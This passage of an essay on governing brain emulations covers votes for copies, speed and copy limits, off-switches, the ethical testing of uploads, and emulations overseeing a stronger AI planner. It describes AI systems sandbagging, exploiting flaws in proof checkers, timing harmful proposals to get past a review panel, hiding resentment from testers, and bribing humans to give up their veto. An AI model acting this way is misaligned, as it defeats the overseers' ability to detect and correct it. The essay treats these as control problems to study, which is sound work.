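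Emulations could also persuade humans to give up the veto. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find people easy to persuade, and they suggest protecting people with special interfaces or guardian AIs. Emulations might only need to offer bribes. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, and emulations could then pay half the world's people $1 million each for about 1% of a year's output. Many people would reasonably accept, but their grandchildren would have no veto and might not receive any of the money.

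This arrangement also becomes harder to tolerate as emulations run faster. A six-week referendum campaign lasts seven subjective months for an emulation running at five times human speed, and 115 years at a thousand times. Emulations that had to wait a century for each result might stop holding referendums.

### Would people let emulations vote?

Humans could avoid these difficulties by giving emulations no votes at all. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about digital minds, defined as computer systems with subjective experience. Fifty of them estimated how many citizens would support rights for such minds ten years after the first one appeared. Their median forecasts were 50% for basic protection from harm and 30% for civil rights such as self-ownership. Only a tenth of the 50 expected a majority of citizens to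 favour civil rights.

The experts disagreed widely, and the sample probably contains too many people who already take digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad also told the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a trained AI created by 2040. People might be more generous to an emulation than to a trained AI, especially if they had known the person it was copied from.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* provides some experimental evidence for this. Across five experiments, 3,455 participants imagined future AI that looked and behaved exactly like a human. On average, they thought even the most advanced systems were about as conscious as an ant. Their ratings were higher if the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and highest if a human had gradually turned into the AI while keeping their memories. But participants were rating consciousness, and someone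 can believe that an emulation feels pain without wanting to give it a vote. The ratings also varied widely, so politics could become bitterly divided.

*Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, describes a 2021 survey by Martínez and Winter of a representative sample of American adults. Only about a third accepted or leaned towards legal personhood for sentient AI.

A minority of that size could still win once some emulations had votes. Suppose 300 of the town's 1,000 humans want to give every copy a vote, and the other 700 oppose it. If the emulations all side with the 300, only 401 of them are needed to win by 701 to 700. Humans would lose control of the voting rule while still making up 71% of the electorate. So a government that intends to limit the votes of copies should put the limit in its constitution before it gives any emulations the vote.

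It could also give emulations some rights and withhold others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for giving digital people much the same economic rights as Salib and Goldstein propose, but warns that some rights would make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Halina's emulation could then have a bank account and legal protection from torture, but no vote. She would still oversee the planner that runs the country's hospitals and power grid, which would give her far more influence over Tomas's life than a vote would.

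### Separate countries

Humans and emulations might each have their own government. Humans could keep all or part of Earth, while emulations governed themselves elsewhere, perhaps in space. Emulations could work and trade in human territory as foreigners do, without voting there. This would prevent emulations from diluting human votes, and every emulation could still vote under its own government.

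Each government would police its own border, but an emulation can cross a border through a data cable. It could rent a computer in human territory, or buy the company that owns the computer. Hanson thinks emulations could easily buy the rest of the Earth but would only care about securing energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. If any of these ran short, they might want more of the Earth. A human government could ban foreign ownership of land and power stations, but it would have to enforce the ban against a much richer neighbour.

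The plan's main weakness is the neighbour's wealth. Bostrom and Shulman note that most resources, even within the solar system, are in outer space, and that a society with access to them could soon dwarf one without it. They think a race to grow is more likely than a damaging early attack, and once one side had overwhelming military power, it could easily coerce the other. They want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, and tentatively suggest that existing humanity should control perhaps 10% of all accessible resources. A division that left humans with only Earth would give them a minute fraction of those resources. It would also make the legal line between the two groups as visible as possible, which Grace warns against in the argument about theft.

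Separation doesn't suit Halina's job either, because her emulation would oversee the planner and so hold power inside the human country. Making her a foreigner would keep her out of that country's elections, but the government would already have given her many of the decisions that elections are supposed to settle.

### Limiting copies and speed

A government could instead limit how many emulations exist. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Any such society would soon ration births or make parents post a bond to cover the child's needs, and a government could apply the same rules to copying emulations.

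Cheaper computing would weaken a bond requirement but not a quota. If an emulation costs $20,000 a year to run and savings earn 5%, a bond that supports it indefinitely must be $400,000. If running it costs two cents an hour, the bond falls to about $3,500, which would no longer stop people from creating large numbers of voters. A quota would still limit the number of emulations. If it let a population of 10,000 grow by 7% a year, emulations would take about 200 years to match eight billion humans, compared with 20 months if they doubled every month.

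Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of copies made illegally, so that breaking the quota wouldn't win an election. That removes one motive for cheating, but an owner might still want illegal copies as workers or soldiers.

The first emulations would be hard to hide. A single emulation would need 20,000 chips by the 2026 estimate. At up to 700 watts per chip, it would draw as much as 14 megawatts before cooling, so inspectors could find it from its electricity supply. If engineers later distilled an emulation to run on one chip, anyone could hide it at home. A quota in one country also achieves little if a neighbouring country has none, so governments would need to agree on a treaty while emulations still used enough power to be found.

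A speed limit would help Tomas follow politics and respond before decisions were final. An inspector could check it by comparing the emulation's internal clock with an ordinary one. Employers could get around the economic effects by running more copies, so a speed limit is of little use without a copying limit. It is harder to decide whether to exempt overseers like Halina, who need speed to keep up with trained AI. An exemption for officials would let the most powerful minds run the fastest. Hanson expects rulers among emulations to run faster than their subordinates anyway, because speed helps them coordinate large organizations.

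Dearnaley would allow few of these advantages without conditions. He thinks backups might be harmless, but wants anyone who uses riskier abilities to accept, for example, less mental privacy, changes that make them care more about others, or supervision by a stronger and well-aligned AI.

### Who holds the switch?

Officials can't enforce a limit on copying or speed unless they know what programs computers are running. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to monitor even privately owned machines. Governments could license any computer large enough to run an emulation and send in a digital inspector, like those Shulman imagined for rival states. The inspector's memory would be erased after each visit, and if its code were public, owners could check that it kept their secrets. Better cryptography might still help some owners hide what they were doing.

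A stronger rule would give humans physical custody of the emulations. Humans would own the buildings where the emulations run, guard the doors and control the electricity, so they could switch off Halina's emulation if it broke the rules.

The law might allow this even if she had full legal personhood. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) examines how US law would treat an AI with a fundamental right to continue existing. It distinguishes a kill-switch, which deletes the AI, from an off-switch, which saves its state so someone can restart it. Governments already quarantine the sick, commit people to hospital against their will and hold suspects before trial. Alexander and Simon argue that similar principles would permit a mandatory off-switch, subject to regular safety review, in almost every case that matters for safety, though deletion would be much harder to justify.

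They add that an AI with rights might accept suspension more readily than one that humans could delete at will. That seems plausible for an emulation, which would inherit a human's fear of death and could understand a court order. But a suspended emulation would still fall behind. If the other overseers run at five times human speed, they would gain five months of experience while Halina's emulation was suspended for a month.

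A legal right to use the switch doesn't protect humans if they are afraid to use it. Suppose the emulations and the planner have run the hospitals for twenty years. If humans cut the power, patients could die that night, and the emulations would know it. To keep the threat believable, the government would need doctors, engineers and simpler software that could take over for weeks without help. It would have to pay for them every year, even when the emulations behaved perfectly and the standby staff looked like a waste of money.

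### Dividing offices among different people

The government could also have emulations restrain one another. Halina's clan might oversee the planner while a second clan audited the results and a third supervised the police. The government could limit how many posts any clan held. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly control any autonomous security force, to make a coup harder.

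The clans should come from different people because copies share weaknesses. A panel of twelve Halinas might be hardly safer than one, since an attacker who stole Halina's file could try thousands of lies and threats on it until one worked, then use it on all twelve.

The clans would enforce this rule themselves, because each would have a reason to report the others' abuses. They could evade it by making a deal with each other, or by passing off a copy from one clan as a member of another. Normal punishments might not deter them. Bostrom and Shulman note that the threat of prison or death has little effect on minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, so courts might have to target what the group wants, or whoever created it.

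Rivalry between clans protects Tomas only if the clans need something from him. Otherwise, they could watch each other closely for theft from emulations but ignore theft from humans. If human voters could appoint and dismiss the auditors, at least one clan would have a reason to take his complaints seriously.

### When the authors of the rules grow weak

Humans would write these rules while they still controlled the computers, but would need them most after losing that control. The voting rules, the veto and the border between countries would then last only if emulations chose to respect them, whether from affection, habit or fear that breaking them would endanger their own rights.

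Such rules can last a long time. The United States Constitution has been in force for 237 years, though with many amendments and a civil war. Suppose emulations respected a human veto for 237 subjective years. If they ran at human speed, the veto would outlast Tomas and his grandchildren. At five times human speed, it would last 47 calendar years, which might be enough for Tomas. At a thousand times human speed, it would last twelve weeks. Bostrom and Shulman worry about wars and revolutions for the same reason.

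A speed limit therefore does more to prolong the other rules than any voting system, but enforcing it requires control of the hardware. How long humans could keep that control depends mostly on how fast the hardware multiplies. Suppose there are 20 emulations at first, each in its own data centre, and each data centre needs one human inspector. If the number of data centres doubled every two years, inspection would occupy all eight billion people after 57 years. If it doubled every month, this would take 29 months. Long before then, humans would hand inspection over to emulations or trained AI, and human control of the hardware would also depend on the inspectors' goodwill.

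Humans would also lose control early if emulations could use robots to build their own chips and power stations, or if the standby hospital staff retired and nobody replaced them. Humans might control a few dozen slow overseers for decades if the country could manage without them, but might lose control of billions of essential workers within months, even if the law still gave humans control of every switch.

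Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two sides could make goodwill last by appointing "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Emulations could fill this role. Humans might choose someone deeply committed to minority rights, save a copy of her emulation, and start each new enforcer from that copy so that her values never had time to drift. Bostrom and Shulman would go further and create a large majority of digital minds that wanted to uphold the agreement, though they recognize that designing minds to consent raises ethical problems.

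Both sides would find it hard to trust the guard. If they build it together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other can't find. If the less skilled side builds it and the other only inspects it, it may not be capable enough. Humans would probably become the less skilled side, so they would have to choose and test the guard early. A scanned brain might leave less room for deliberate sabotage than a mind designed from scratch, but nobody could read through it to check for sabotage.

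An emulated guard who is repeatedly restarted from the same saved file could in principle enforce a rule for thousands of subjective years. But like a saved copy of Halina asked to judge her successor, the guard would depend on others for news, and they could leave out anything they didn't want her to stop. Anyone who replaced the file could change every later guard, so humans would need to keep a copy that no emulation could reach and be able to check that the guard on duty matched it.

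## How could the first emulations be chosen and tested without wronging them?

Humans have to choose someone to scan before they can appoint an emulated guard or overseer. The earliest choices would matter most, because the first emulations would probably help decide what came next. In the comments under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth says his goal is to become an early emulation and shape the new world's culture, regulations and technology. He would then try to upload many "rationalists", members of the online community where he published the essay. He doesn't want to rule alone, but his answer suggests that even a well-meaning first emulation would fill the second batch with people like himself. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on decision theory and AI safety, asked why the first batch would upload anyone else once it had power.

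In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare choosing whom to emulate first to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They think an emulation would inevitably become superintelligent. That seems too strong for early emulations, which may run at only about five times human speed. But copies of a single scanned person could still fill a large share of the world's important posts.

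### Whom to scan

Feygin and colleagues would advertise worldwide for volunteers rather than hold a popular election. Applicants would have to be aged 21 to 65, with no brain injury, violent conviction or serious psychiatric diagnosis, such as narcissistic personality disorder or schizophrenia. The project's staff and their families could not apply, because they might feel pressure to volunteer. The selectors would look for compassionate people who are content with their lives, dislike conflict, and care more about other people's welfare than about power or tradition. After several rounds of questionnaires, the remaining candidates would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

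The long stay with the researchers is the best part of the plan. Researchers would see how candidates behave when they aren't filling in a form, and candidates would have time to change their minds. Some of the other criteria are harder to defend. An overseer who dislikes conflict might approve a proposal she should veto. The age and health limits also fit badly with a scan that destroys the brain. Feygin and colleagues plan lifelong support for the volunteer, as if she would survive, but Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* likens the likely procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A dying volunteer like Halina Brandt gives up much less than a healthy one, but her illness may already have affected her brain, and she may not live long enough to complete the long stay.

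Asking for volunteers may also attract the wrong people. The main benefit that Feygin and colleagues can offer is a form of immortality. They would make one round of tests long and tedious so that half-hearted applicants drop out, but someone who badly wanted power would sit through it. If, for example, 2% of people craved power over others and were ten times as likely as everyone else to volunteer, they would make up about 17% of applicants. A project could reduce this problem by approaching people who hadn't applied, such as an administrator nominated by her staff, but it would have to make refusing easy.

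It would be difficult to find a group of candidates that most of the world accepted. Feygin and colleagues want candidates from many cultures, partly because people would more easily accept an emulation that knew their traditions, but they also want candidates who don't care much about tradition. Wei Dai saw a similar problem with Wyeth's suggestion to choose the first batches for philosophical competence. Wei Dai thinks such competence goes with atheism, so the candidates would not represent humanity and many people would oppose them. Different countries and religions could each nominate candidates, who would all have to pass the same safety checks. Those checks would have to test conduct, not belief, or the selectors could use them to remove anyone they disagreed with.

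### How well does screening work?

One commenter on Wyeth's essay describes meeting a chief executive who was charming, good with people and almost completely amoral. An interview panel might well have chosen him. The same commenter worries about otherwise decent people who want strict control over how others live, and no psychiatric diagnosis would rule them out.

Employers try to detect dishonest applicants with integrity tests, which are usually questionnaires. Researchers judge a test by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later conduct, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) pooled 665 such correlations in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* and concluded that the tests predicted misconduct substantially.

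In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) applied stricter standards to the evidence. Across 104 studies, they estimated that the tests predicted misconduct at work with a validity of 0.32, but the figure depended heavily on who reported the misconduct. In a reply to critics, they said that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could check met their standards.

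Suppose that 5% of apparently decent people would become ruthless if they had great power, that test scores and ruthlessness both follow bell curves, and that the tests predict ruthlessness as well as they predict misconduct at work. The table shows the chance that a candidate for overseer who outscored 99% of people is still among that 5%.

| Who reported the misconduct | Validity | Chance that the candidate is ruthless |
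|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.11 | 2.8% |
| Employers' records | 0.15 | 2.2% |
| All sources combined | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| The employees themselves | 0.42 | 0.2% |

The last row probably makes the tests look better than they are, because someone who is frank on one questionnaire is likely to be frank on another. The first two rows may be too pessimistic, since colleagues can report, and records can include, only what someone noticed. Even the worst figure is better than 5%. But these studies concern ordinary employees, and nobody has checked an integrity test against how people use nearly absolute power. Candidates for emulation would also have far more reason to cheat than applicants for a shop job.

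A person's record may be harder to fake. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, used the files of Chicago's 12,000 to 13,000 police officers to predict who would commit misconduct over the following two years. The riskiest 1% were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit it on duty, but the average was only 1.9%, so about 87% of that group committed none. The riskiest 5% accounted for only about 22% of the total. If the city had removed them all and the other officers had behaved as before, the rate among those who remained would have been only 18% lower than the original average.

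The best warning sign was a pattern of past complaints, even minor ones and ones that investigators hadn't upheld. Halina's reputation for fairness may come mostly from her superiors, so the selectors should read every complaint that a nurse, clerk or patient made about her. Finding no complaints would be mildly reassuring.

### One person, a team or a mixed group

Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers at the same time. The members could restrain a rogue colleague and start by designing safeguards for everyone else. Wyeth wants to emulate more than ten people, and perhaps eventually everyone, at least once the technology has been well tested. If some turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

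A larger group protects well against bad luck, but much less well against a bad selection process. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody rigged the selection, or that the tests favoured a dangerous trait nobody had thought of, so that most of the group is dangerous. Choosing a hundred people in the same way wouldn't reduce that risk, but having several independent organizations each choose some of the members would.

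Safety researchers are especially likely to make the same mistakes as each other, because they have similar training and read the same papers. A group that also included a judge, a nurse and a farmer might be slower to design safeguards, but more likely to notice when a clever proposal would hurt people like them. The first group of emulations would have to be small, because each new person would need another expensive scan.

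Wei Dai considers carefully selected uploads "somewhat ok", but much scarier than his own plan to pause AI until people understand how to make reliable progress in philosophy. He worries that power would corrupt the uploads, and he would want a pause of several decades first. Wyeth doubts that a pause could last that long, because cheaper computing would make it harder to enforce over time.

### Testing Halina in stages

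Suppose Halina passes the screening and a team scans her brain. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose testing an emulation on a wide range of skills and comparing it with the original. They want a minimum set of standard tests but warn that fidelity is hard to reduce to one number. Some brain processes may have effects that nobody would notice without specifically looking for them.

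The team could begin by measuring how consistent Halina's own judgement is. In the months before the scan, she decides 400 difficult hospital cases, and later she decides them again without seeing her first answers. If she gives the same answer in 85% of them, a faithful emulation should match her about as often. With 400 cases, chance can easily move the result by three or four percentage points, so the test would detect a fall to 75% but might miss a fall to 82%. It would also miss any change that appears only in situations unlike those in a hospital.

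People who know Halina could check things that no questionnaire covers. Linssen and Koene warn that errors in tracing synapses could erase or distort memories, and Tomas might notice that the memory of a childhood holiday was missing before any technician did. But he badly wants his sister back, so he may excuse whatever else is wrong. Nurses who worked under her would be better judges of how she treats people with less power, although neither they nor Tomas have seen her run a country.

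The emulation should then live for a long time at human speed, with ordinary work and company. Faults in the learning rules change a person's character slowly, so they may take months or years to show. This pace also lets friends keep up. A Gizmodo article about Sandberg's ideas raises the question of whether emulations have a right to live in real time, so that they can interact properly with the rest of society.

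Each year of this testing covers only one subjective year, and an overseer running at five times human speed would live through that in ten weeks. The team could run a second copy ahead of the overseer. In two calendar years at five times human speed, she would live through ten subjective years and reveal many problems before the overseer reached the same age. But she would also be a person, and the team would be using her to find out whether she went mad.

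The emulation should receive authority last, and gradually. For the first year, it might only advise human managers. It could then control one ward's budget and later a whole hospital's, while the managers kept the power to reverse its decisions. It would join a panel reviewing the planner's proposals only after that, and the government could still remove it at any time. These steps would show how the emulation handles real patients, flattery and boredom.

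Supervised tests couldn't show what an emulation would do if nobody could dismiss it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) points out that a prisoner can have strong reasons to obey the rules without sharing the prison's aims. The most direct test would be to convince the emulation that it had escaped all supervision, then watch what it did.

### Emma the emulation

Bradley and Saad imagine a company, OpenMind, that in 2080 builds an emulation called Emma by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is incoherent at first and passes through states resembling dreams or psychosis before she can think clearly. Engineers then trick her into believing that she has escaped, or that she can copy herself or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she makes a choice they don't like, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also put her through betrayal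 and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. When she passes, OpenMind sells her services to the public and prepares special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Each of these measures makes sense if Emma is a dangerous machine, but engineers who did the same things to a human would be imprisoning, brainwashing and killing her. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in Emma's treatment: creation for the wrong reasons, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They add that OpenMind would have to show that it wasn't wronging her in some further way, perhaps through harms that humans can't imagine. They argue that ethical testing would be very difficult, though they don't claim it is impossible, and that nobody should build such minds until there is a way to do it.

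The story's scale is hard to believe. Emma goes through about ten million subjective years of tests in just under two calendar years, which would require more than five million times human speed. But the argument doesn't depend on the scale, since deceiving and deleting one person once would be a grave wrong.

Emma, an average of thousands of brains, also differs from Halina in having no settled values, so OpenMind has to create them. A faithful emulation of Halina would start with her adult values, which are the reason for choosing her. If engineers edited the emulation until it passed every test, Halina's record would no longer be good evidence of how it would behave. A project that wants her judgement therefore loses little by giving up brainwashing. If her emulation fails the tests, the government should refuse it the job and leave its mind unaltered.

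### The versions that fail

Destroying emulations would be much harder to avoid, because the first one to run is unlikely to be accurate. Suppose the team is unsure about three settings in the model and tries every combination of ten values for each, which makes 1,000 versions of Halina. If each runs for a subjective week, together they live through about 19 years, much of it perhaps confused or frightened, and the team keeps one and discards the rest. Carboncopies lists the discarding of imperfect emulations among the field's main ethical issues.

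Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". Keeping the other 999 versions running would cost about $350 billion a year. Storing them would be far cheaper, and a later team might be able to repair them. But Bradley and Saad ask what would guarantee that nobody eventually deleted them, and object that making backups creates more minds that could be wronged. It would be better to wake fewer versions. Engineers could test small circuits first, then whole animals, though the animals might suffer too, and start a complete human emulation only when they expected it to be healthy.

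Even a healthy emulation may fail the later tests or dislike the job. If running it costs $350 million in the first year and that cost halves every two years, supporting it indefinitely would take about $1 billion. A project that can't set that money aside before the scan is planning to delete or store the people who turn out to be unsuitable or unwilling.

### Confinement and deception

Halina's emulation would have to live on guarded computers, at least at first. Bradley and Saad argue that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom she has inside. Quarantine is a closer comparison than prison, but it usually ends within weeks, while a security service could always find a reason to keep an emulation for another year. The government would have to set a time limit in advance and let a court enforce it. After that, the emulation could choose its own work and companions, even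 if it still couldn't copy itself freely.

Deception is harder to replace, because a fake chance to escape loses much of its value if the emulation knows it is fake. The government could compromise by warning the emulation that some opportunities to escape will be staged. Airline pilots similarly accept simulated engine failures as part of the job, although they know which failures are simulated, and the emulation wouldn't know which opportunities were staged. Each test would reveal less, since a cautious schemer would behave well throughout. But the schemer would also have to behave well when a real opportunity came, in case it was another test.

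The remaining wrongs matter to different degrees here. Emma suffers stunting because OpenMind impairs abilities she would otherwise have. Holding Halina's emulation to human speed leaves it as capable as Halina was, so its stunting seems much milder. Exploitation would still be a serious worry if the emulation couldn't resign. Any constitution that gave it no vote would deliberately disenfranchise it.

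### Could the benefits justify it?

OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall, or that engineers could give her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Compensation also has to reach the person who suffered, so a comfortable retirement for the final Halina doesn't compensate the 999 discarded ones.

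OpenMind might also claim that holding back would be worse, because a less scrupulous rival would get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, they create the race that each of them fears. That answer is convincing against a company competing for customers, but less so against a government that has to control something like the planner and might lose millions of lives if it appoints the wrong overseer. Even so, the government would have to show that gentler tests wouldn't be enough and that it couldn't keep the planner weak for longer.

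Bradley and Saad argue that the objection to such tests doesn't require certainty that a program can be wronged, a possibility some people would deny. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that an emulation like Emma has interests comparable to a human's below 1%. At 1%, creating and deleting 1,000 versions of Halina would be equivalent, in expectation, to killing ten people. A hospital would need an extraordinary justification to be allowed to run a trial expected to kill that many. Strong scientific evidence that emulations feel nothing would greatly weaken the objection, though some philosophers think that having desires or plans is enough to give a being moral interests.

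### Private owners

An emulation on a private computer could be entirely at its owner's mercy, whereas a government running one might at least answer to courts and newspapers. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) starts from a definition on which someone is vulnerable if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from one other person, and that person is free to refuse. An emulation may depend on its owner in this way for everything it needs, including its continued existence. Young children are almost as vulnerable, but they grow up, and they usually have parents who love them.

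A commenter on Wyeth's essay fears that owners of private servers could do anything to the emulations on them without anyone finding out. Governments might protect the emulations at first, but the commenter expects that protection to weaken gradually. The commenter argues that democracies are stable partly because their citizens could rise up, which emulations locked inside private servers could not do. Wyeth finds this argument unconvincing and expects people to put a lot of work into a plan once uploading looks practical. But in a separate reply to Wei Dai about preventing extreme suffering, he calls governing a society of emulations a serious challenge and admits that societies with laws against cruelty to animals also have factory farms.

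Chomanski doubts that licences for owners, inspections and ethics boards would protect emulations well enough, because the people running these safeguards would have interests of their own and might know too little to help. He cites research that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He suggests that emulations could earn money and pay competing companies to protect them, or choose to become citizens of whichever country treated them best.

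That might work for cheap emulations with valuable skills. An early one that cost $40,000 an hour to run could hardly earn enough to pay for its electricity, let alone its protection. Leaving a bad owner would also be less of an escape for an emulation than for a person, because it has to move to another computer by sending a copy of itself, and the old owner may secretly keep the original file. The copy that left might never learn that the original was still there.

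Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, recommends that emulations have strict privacy, and that they own their hardware or have it legally protected, since it is in a sense their body. He also mentions encryption and tamper-resistant machines. If an overseer fully owned its hardware, that would conflict with the government's need to be able to suspend the overseer. The government could instead encrypt Halina's file so that starting a copy required three keys, held by a court, the government and a person Halina trusted. No single official could then start a secret copy, though a thief might still steal the emulation while it was running. Bradley and Saad suggest taxing uses of AI that would count as mistreatment if the AI had moral interests, which might restrain a company but wouldn't stop a sadist who had stolen a file.

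### Would mistreatment make emulations dangerous?

Cruel tests could also defeat their own purpose, since even Wyeth concedes that torture could turn an emulation against its original. An emulation that learned that thousands of its predecessors had been deleted might reasonably conclude that it would be deleted too.

Deleting versions that complain can also select for those that hide their resentment, even if no version remembers anything. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 versions resent their treatment, and half of them admit it. If the team deletes those 50, 950 versions remain, of which 50 are resentful. The resentful share has fallen from 10% to about 5%, but all the resentful versions left are hiding it, so the team would have been safer listening to the complaints.

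Erasing an emulation's memories of its tests wouldn't hide them from it for long. Engineers need records of the tests to learn from them, and an emulated overseer with access to government files might eventually read them. It would then have reason to doubt every promise, including a true promise to restart it after a suspension. Honest treatment would avoid this distrust, but it can't make an emulation of a ruthless person safe, so the government would still need an off-switch.

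### What could Halina agree to?

Halina can consent to her own scan, with its risk of death and failure. It is less clear whether she can consent for her emulation. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would have to fulfil a contract "it had no part in signing". Chomanski goes further, saying that making an emulation always imposes vulnerability on it without its consent, because it doesn't yet exist to give it.

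Consent seems hopeless in Emma's case. Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind would have to shape her mind before she could agree to anything, and that someone constantly deceived can't give informed consent. Halina's emulation is in a better position because it would remember reading the contract, asking questions and signing, and on the first morning it would probably still agree with the terms.

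That agreement might not last, and if it ends, the contract shouldn't bind the emulation. If the emulation is the same person as Halina, it should have the rights of a patient in a medical trial, who can withdraw after signing. If it is a new person, Halina is more like a parent, and parents can't sign away a child's freedom for life. Both views lead to nearly the same rule, so the government can write the contract without deciding whether the emulation is Halina.

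Copies make the problem worse. Halina might agree to let the team make 1,000 versions of her and keep one, because she imagines being the one they keep. But almost every version that wakes up will learn that it won't be kept. The team should therefore ask each version again for its consent, and offer it an alternative to the tests, such as retirement or a pause with a fixed restart date. If the team can honour only three refusals, it shouldn't wake more than three versions at a time.

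When Halina consents to the scan, she can still decide who keeps her file, how many copies they may start, which tests they may run first and when they must destroy the file. She can also agree that her emulation may be removed from office without a reason, since nobody has a right to oversee the planner. But she can't agree on its behalf that it will never resign, or that its owner may hurt it.

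Tomas hasn't signed anything either, though his sister's memories include his debts, his illnesses and things he told her in confidence. Feygin and colleagues expect the volunteer's relatives to lose much of their privacy too, and would consider extending informed consent and later support to them. Whoever held a copy of Halina could ask it about Tomas, and threaten it if it refused to answer, even though nobody yet knows how to read memories directly from a scan.

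## Could emulations stay in control of AI stronger than themselves?

Suppose the government treats Halina Brandt's emulation well, and the emulation proves as fair in office as she was. It still has to direct an AI planner that may be better than any human at medicine, engineering and persuasion. The emulation's good intentions protect Tomas only if it can tell what the planner is doing and stop it.

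### Checking work she couldn't do herself

A weaker mind can supervise a stronger one when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If the planner proves a theorem, a simple program can check every step, so Halina's emulation doesn't have to understand the proof. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth considers an AI that runs on a sealed computer and that people ask only for proofs. He thinks it could still cheat by exploiting a flaw in the checking program, or by deliberately failing to prove some theorems so that people underestimate it.

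Most of the planner's work is harder to check than a proof. If it proposes closing forty small hospitals and building six large ones, the effects will take years to appear, and the emulation will have to rely on the planner's own forecasts. Running fast gives the emulation more time to read them, but an amateur chess player given five hours per move instead of one will still lose to a good chess program.

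Catching most of the harmful proposals could be enough if the government acts on what it catches. Suppose the planner makes one harmful proposal a week, and a panel of emulations has a 99% chance of catching each one. If the panel merely rejects those it catches, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

If the government shuts the planner down the first time the panel catches a harmful proposal, the chance that one gets through is only 1%. But a planner that expected this would wait until it had a proposal the panel was unlikely to understand. And a government whose hospitals depended on the planner might excuse the first harmful proposal as an honest mistake.

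### A second transition

Overseers who controlled this year's planner would then have to deal with its successors. In her talk, Salamon expects that a world with emulations will eventually have either AI designed by emulated researchers or a lasting halt to research. She therefore judges emulation by whether it makes a controlled transition to stronger AI more likely, rather than an uncontrolled one, extinction or totalitarianism. She thinks it probably does, mainly because a leading project could use its lead over rivals as time for research.

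If emulated researchers ran at five times human speed, instead of the thousand times she assumed, a four-year lead would give them 20 years of research time. That would still be valuable, but human researchers have already worked on controlling AI for about 20 years without solving the problem.

Salamon also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke, the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Part of the reason is that computers keep getting faster, so careless programmers can do more by brute force. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so to them the computers would seem to stay the same speed. This helps only if new chips make emulations faster, which is doubtful while each emulation runs on thousands of chips that have to exchange signals at every step. Better algorithms would also keep making AI stronger,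 regardless of chip speed.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the arrival of trained AI in a world of emulations as a second transition with its own risk of catastrophe. *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's summary, lists his reasons for thinking this transition might go better than a direct transition to AI. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so new AI would change less, and less suddenly. The gap in ability between the AI and its controllers would be smaller, especially if some emulations were smarter than humans. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing.

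Against this, people would have to survive two transitions instead of one. Let r₀ be the risk of catastrophe if trained AI arrives directly, r₁ the risk from the arrival of emulations, and r₂ the risk from trained AI afterwards. Emulation first is safer only if

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) > 1 − r₀

If r₀ is 20% and r₁ is 8%, r₂ has to be below 13%, so emulations would have to cut the risk from trained AI by about a third just to offset the danger they bring. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk from both transitions is unclear. He thought the case for emulation was stronger for anyone who doubted that biological humans could work out how to control AI.

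Both arguments assumed that emulations would come first. If current forecasts are right, human-level trained AI will come first instead, which removes much of the benefit Bostrom hoped for. Twenty emulations running at five times human speed would not be numerous or fast compared with the AI already running. Salamon briefly raised a sequence that fits 2026 better, in which a partly controlled AI builds emulations and the emulations then build a more capable AI. People would then need to pause the advance of trained AI for long enough to build the emulations and let them do some research, and the second transition would begin when people allowed trained AI to advance again.

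### A goal defined by what Halina would conclude

The emulation wouldn't need to catch the planner's bad proposals if the planner's goal were to do what Halina would want after thinking everything through. In 2012, Paul Christiano tried to define such a goal mathematically. Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity, meaning that programmers specify a way of arriving at values instead of the values themselves. Christiano thought his version was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it solved the control problem.

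Technicians first collect detailed data about Halina's brain. They then define H as the mathematical model of her that best explains the data. Nobody has to find this model, because the definition can refer to a search through all possible models even if no real computer could finish that search.

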